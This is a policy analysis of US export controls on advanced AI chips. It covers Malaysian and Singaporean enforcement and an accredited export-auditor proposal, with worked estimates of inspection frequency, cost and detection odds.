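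The new controls came in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule of 19 November, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia and Singapore, among other countries. The rule exempts companies with an American headquarters or parent if the sale meets certain reporting requirements. BIS also said it would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and might respond with import restrictions or tighter chip licensing.

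Malaysia has cooperated in several ways. Since July 2025 it has required a permit to export or tranship high-performance American AI chips. In November BIS blacklisted Megaspeed and six affiliates, three of them registered in Malaysia, and the Malaysian government then told the operators of 117 approved data centre projects not to do business with the blacklisted companies. It also plans to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, with help from customs (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*).

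But Malaysia doesn't have a full list of the companies that hold the chips. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) quotes the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asking how his country could enforce the American rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips". The export permit doesn't help much, since a smuggler won't apply for one.

Pre-shipment inspection could supply the missing list. Malaysia could require a report like Indonesia's for every shipment of AI chips, which would also list the chips' serial numbers and the address of the data centre. The WTO's rules would allow this. Malaysian customs would then know who had imported which chips, and anyone who later visited the data centre could check the chips there against the report.

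However, Malaysia's cooperation has limits. Some of its data centre projects depend on demand from Chinese AI companies (Mustaffa, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, 2026). Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepts American conditions on chips that American companies make in Malaysia, but rejects any condition that would stop Chinese companies from investing there (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026). His government has also asked Washington to clarify how the new rule treats data centres that serve third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026).

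The policy is still unsettled. By 6 December Anwar had told two ministers to meet chipmakers and assess the impact of the restrictions, which could affect tens of thousands of jobs, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026). An inspector working for Malaysia might therefore have orders to look for missing chips but not to ask which Chinese companies were renting the rest.

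Singapore was reviewing the rule in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). It had earlier charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading the suppliers of AI servers about who would use them. Because the charge was fraud, Singapore could act under its own law without enforcing American export controls. It might be able to help by bringing similar charges against people who lie to inspectors.

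### An importing country that gains from diversion

Brokers in a country with few data centres of its own might earn a 5% commission on $1 billion of servers passing through to China each year. The country would gain $50 million and have little use for the chips that BIS could withhold. Its government could nominally satisfy Washington by hiring a firm to compare labels with invoices when the servers arrive. The certificates would be accurate, but they would not prevent the servers from being sent on to China a week later.

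BIS could refuse certificates from such a country, or accept them only if BIS officers could repeat some of the inspections. It could also threaten to restrict other trade with the country, which is presumably why the November rule mentions import restrictions. But this threat may lead a government that discovers a large diversion to keep quiet, if it thinks BIS will treat the discovery as proof that it tolerated the diversion. BIS could reduce this risk by promising to count prompt reports in a country's favour.

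China would be an even less suitable client for checks on where chips go, because its companies receive the diverted chips. But the Chinese government might be willing to pay inspectors to confirm that a chip has no hidden functions, including any that report its location, since its internet regulator has already questioned Nvidia about backdoors.

### The export auditor proposal

In March 2026, Onni Aarne and Grunewald proposed that BIS accredit independent, for-profit firms as export auditors. Importers of certain goods would have to hire an auditor to look for signs of diversion after delivery. The proposal also covers chipmaking equipment, which is too large to smuggle easily, so auditors would mainly check who was using it and for what.

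Suppose a cloud company in Kuala Lumpur wants fifty servers containing 400 H100s in total. It hires an accredited audit firm, whose audit plan BIS has approved. After delivery, the auditor visits at random times, checks that the number of servers matches the number it expects, and picks a few for closer inspection. It reports any evidence of a violation to BIS, which investigates. BIS can penalise an auditor that doesn't carry out its plan.

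Auditors could replace some visits with cheaper methods if BIS agreed. Aarne and Grunewald want auditors to compete by finding better ways to detect diversion, since a firm that did the job for less would win more customers.

BIS could introduce the requirement through a licence exception or a licence condition. Under an exception, the cloud company could import the servers without a licence as long as it used an auditor. This would save it weeks or months of waiting, so it would have a strong reason to take part. But BIS would no longer review the buyer before the sale, and a front company could receive its first shipment before any auditor had visited. Under a licence condition, BIS would review the buyer as it does now and also require audits. This would be slower, but it seems the better choice for a new or little-known company.

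Both options work only where the buyer would otherwise need a licence. When the proposal came out, BIS was not enforcing a general licence requirement for AI chips going to Malaysia or Singapore, so the options would have had little use there. The November rule has changed that. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027. BIS could add an audit option when it revises the rule.

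The rule also gives auditors something to monitor long after delivery. A data centre that starts providing large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies needs a licence from that point, even if it bought the chips for another purpose. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

### Who could be an auditor

Aarne and Grunewald would let several kinds of company apply, including the four biggest accounting firms, inspection firms such as SGS, Bureau Veritas and TÜV, and new specialists. Accounting firms are used to tracing ownership and sales, while inspection firms have staff in many countries who know how to examine goods. Both may not have people who can check a chip's attestation, so most auditors would need training or a partner.

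Manufacturers could also apply to be auditors, which is a weakness in the proposal. Nvidia knows its chips best, but it would be auditing its own customers. BIS bars its testing laboratories from having a financial interest in the sale, and it should apply the same rule to auditors. An accounting firm that earns large fees from a cloud company for other work has a similar conflict of interest.

BIS already does comparable work for its Validated End-User programme, where it vets companies, reads their regular reports, arranges visits and can withdraw approval. Aarne and Grunewald estimate, with high uncertainty, that three full-time staff could set up the auditor programme in two to five months, and that six to fourteen could run it. The staff running it would equal 2% to 5% of the 299 positions in BIS's enforcement unit.

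Those staff may cost as much as the audits. The enforcement unit's budget of $122 million is about $408,000 per position, including travel, computers and other expenses. At that rate, a team of six to fourteen would cost $2.4 million to $5.7 million a year.

### What 70 visits a month would cover

Aarne and Grunewald estimate that about 70 inspections a month for every million AI chips would give inspectors a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months. They put the cost at $2.5 million a year, or 0.005% of the chips' purchase value.

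Seventy visits a month is 840 a year, so each visit would cost about $3,000, and each chip would cost $2.50 a year to monitor. Those 840 visits are more than half the number of end-use checks BIS now makes each year for all goods.

The 95% figure also implies how many chips each visit has to cover. Suppose every chip has the same chance *p* of being at a site that auditors visit in a given month, and each month's choice is independent of the last. The chance that a chip's site gets no visit for six months is (1 − *p*)⁶, which has to be 5%:

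*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 0.39

Each month, the auditors therefore have to visit sites holding 39% of the chips. With a million chips and 70 visits, each visit would cover about 5,600 chips, or 700 servers with eight chips each. These would draw about 7 megawatts before cooling, so the estimate assumes fairly large data centres.

An honest data centre would have nearly five visits a year under this system. If the million chips were at 179 sites of 5,600 each, auditors would make 70 visits a month, compared with 30 if they visited each site exactly once every six months. The extra visits make the timing unpredictable, so that a company can't safely sell its chips just after a visit.

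On average, the first visit would come about two and a half months after a diversion. In the Super Micro case, auditors would probably have arrived too late to stop the servers that allegedly went to China within about three weeks in 2025. But the buyer placed its orders over two years, so BIS could have blocked the later orders if an auditor had found the first servers missing.

### What if the chips are at small sites?

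The cost depends heavily on the size of the data centres. The table shows how many visits auditors would need if a million chips were at sites of equal size. It assumes each visit still costs about $3,000.

| Chips per site | Number of sites | Visits a month | Cost a year | Cost per chip a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,600 | 179 | 70 | $2.5 million | $2.50 |
| 400 | 2,500 | 980 | $35 million | $35 |
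| 80 | 12,500 | 4,900 | $175 million | $175 |

Visits to small sites would be quicker, but inspectors would still have to travel, so the saving might be modest. Aarne and Grunewald treat their $2.5 million as an upper bound because they expect auditors to find cheaper methods. Judging by the table, that figure could easily be too low if many of the chips are at small sites.

A $3,000 inspection costs about $0.54 a chip at a site with 5,600 chips, but $375 a chip at a site with a single eight-chip server. This difference may explain why Avellar and Grunewald would reserve on-site visits for high-risk exports.

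Sites vary in size, and Aarne and Grunewald assume that auditors would visit the larger ones more often. This would be efficient if smugglers chose chips at random, but they don't, and an average over all chips can hide a weakness at small sites.

Say that 30 large data centres hold 30,000 chips each and 250 small ones hold 400 each. Auditors visit every large site once a month, which leaves 40 visits for the small sites, or 16% of them. Over six months, the chance of a visit to a particular small site is:

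1 − 0.84⁶ ≈ 0.65

A smuggler would rent a small site, where the chance of a visit is 65%. The programme appears to meet its target because the chance for the average chip is 96%. To give all 280 sites a 39% chance each month, auditors would need 110 visits instead of 70, which would raise the cost to about $3.9 million but still seems worth paying for. Auditors could also visit a small site more often if its owner was new or had no obvious use for the chips.

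### Refused entry and staged visits

If the owners of 10% of the chips always refused entry, inspectors couldn't check those chips, and the overall chance of detection would fall from 95% to about 86%. Extra visits elsewhere could never raise it above 90%. BIS should therefore treat an unexplained refusal as a failed inspection and stop further sales to that buyer until an inspector gets in.

This only works on buyers who want more chips. A front company that has already sold all its chips has no reason to care. BIS could deal with this by splitting large orders into batches and allowing each new batch only after an auditor had found the previous one in use. A genuine cloud company would sometimes have to wait, but it usually installs a large order in stages anyway.

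Staged visits are harder to handle. If replicas fool half of all inspectors, the chance of detection within six months falls to about 73%. Doubling the number of visits would bring it back to 95%, but only if each inspector had an independent chance of noticing. A replica good enough to fool the first inspector will probably fool the second, so it would be better to spend the money on a more thorough test.

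If a tenth of 700 servers were fake, inspectors who switched on 30 at random and checked their attestation would have a 96% chance of finding at least one fake. If only one server were fake, the chance would be about 4%. The 95% figure is therefore realistic only for large diversions, unless inspectors count and verify every server.

$3,000 probably would not pay for all this. It might cover two people for a day and a short flight. A specialist who tests dozens of servers in a remote location could cost several times as much. Even at $30,000 a visit, monitoring would cost only $25 per chip a year at large sites.

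### Compared with a traditional inspection fee

At Kenya's 0.60% rate, inspecting a $50,000 chip would cost $300 if the fee had no cap, or 120 times the proposed annual cost of an audit. With the cap, inspecting fifty servers worth $20 million would cost $3,500, which is $8.75 a chip and close to the assumed cost of an audit visit.

The larger difference is that a traditional importer pays once, while a data centre would keep paying for as long as it had the chips. A data centre with 400 chips would get about 4.7 audit visits a year, at a total annual cost of roughly $14,000. Over four years, this would come to $140 a chip, or 0.28% of the purchase price. At a site with only 80 chips, it would be $700 a chip, or 1.4%, more than the 1% that governments typically paid inspection firms in the 1990s.

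Few buyers would abandon a purchase over these sums. The low cost also weakens the case for letting each buyer hire its own auditor. Aarne and Grunewald argue that a privately funded programme would grow with the market, while BIS depends on Congress for money. But BIS has asked for an extra $179 million for enforcement, which is 70 times what it would cost to audit a million chips at large sites. If Congress refused, BIS could seek authority to charge buyers a fee and hire the auditors itself.

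### If the buyer pays the auditor

The proposal relies on accreditation, approved audit plans and penalties to keep auditors honest. These would probably stop auditors from skipping visits, but they would do less to stop careless inspections, and buyers with something to hide would soon learn which firms were lax. Competition would make the problem worse if customers cared only about price and an easy pass.

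BIS could copy three of the changes that made pollution auditors in Gujarat more truthful: random assignment, payment from a central fund and repeat checks. Buyers would pay a fixed fee into the fund, so funding would still grow with the market. BIS would assign an accredited firm to each site at random and rotate the firms regularly. Repeating 5% of the 840 annual visits would cost about $126,000 a year.

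Firms would then compete for BIS's approval, and the agency could give more work to those that found the most problems confirmed by other inspectors. It could also test the firms by having a cooperative data centre hide a few replicas among its servers.

Repeat visits would also help deter bribery. An auditor who earns $3,000 for a visit may be vouching for 5,600 chips worth $280 million, so a smuggler could afford to offer far more than the fee. A bribe is worth less to the smuggler if another inspector might arrive the following week.

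The audit market might be too small for much competition. Auditing a million chips would bring in $2.5 million a year, which three or four firms would have to share. The market would be larger if audits also covered chipmaking equipment.

### Entering a foreign data centre

A BIS licence condition can require the buyer to admit auditors without notice, but the host country may still object to a private firm collecting evidence for the US government. Malaysia might accept the inspections if its own officials could attend and receive the results. In return, BIS could share the list of importers that Malaysia has requested.

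China is unlikely to agree to anything similar. Carlson and Huneke write that China has made it harder for its nationals to help enforce other countries' rules, even outside China. They also cite the US Department of Homeland Security's view that audits in Xinjiang may not be credible evidence about forced labour. Even if Nvidia resumed H200 sales to China, export auditors probably could not check those chips without an agreement between the US and Chinese governments.

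### Protecting the data centre's secrets

Data centre owners will worry about what an auditor sees, such as customers' names, security arrangements and the layout of the racks. The auditor needs little beyond serial numbers and attestation results to confirm that the chips are present. BIS could limit the auditor's reports to those facts and evidence of a violation, much as the WTO Agreement limits what an inspection firm may tell the government that hired it.

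Checking for remote use by Chinese companies is more intrusive, because the auditor has to read bills and customer records. The auditor could examine these on the premises and report only whether any customer needed a licence.

Avellar and Grunewald propose that inspectors upload photographs and inventory records to a database run by BIS. A central record would help BIS notice a serial number that appeared in two places. But a collection of rack plans and photographs from data centres around the world would attract spies, and Aarne and Grunewald describe BIS's computer systems as outdated. It might be safer for inspectors to keep the photographs and send BIS only the serial numbers and findings.

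### Who pays when an auditor is wrong?

Under SGS's standard terms, its liability for a $3,000 inspection would be $20,000, which is tiny compared with $280 million of chips. But making inspectors liable for the chips' full value would probably drive every firm out of the market, since no insurer would cover that risk for such a small fee.

Aarne and Grunewald would let BIS penalise auditors for failing to carry out the approved plan, which is a reasonable compromise. An honest auditor can control whether it makes the visits and runs the tests, but can't guarantee that nobody will fool it. The penalty should still be large enough to matter. If an auditor monitoring a million chips had a 10% chance each year of paying a $5 million fine, it would need to charge an extra 50 cents per chip each year to cover the expected cost.

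This arrangement makes BIS responsible for the quality of the plan. If BIS approved a plan that only required auditors to count boxes and read labels, an auditor could follow every step, miss a warehouse full of replicas and owe nothing.
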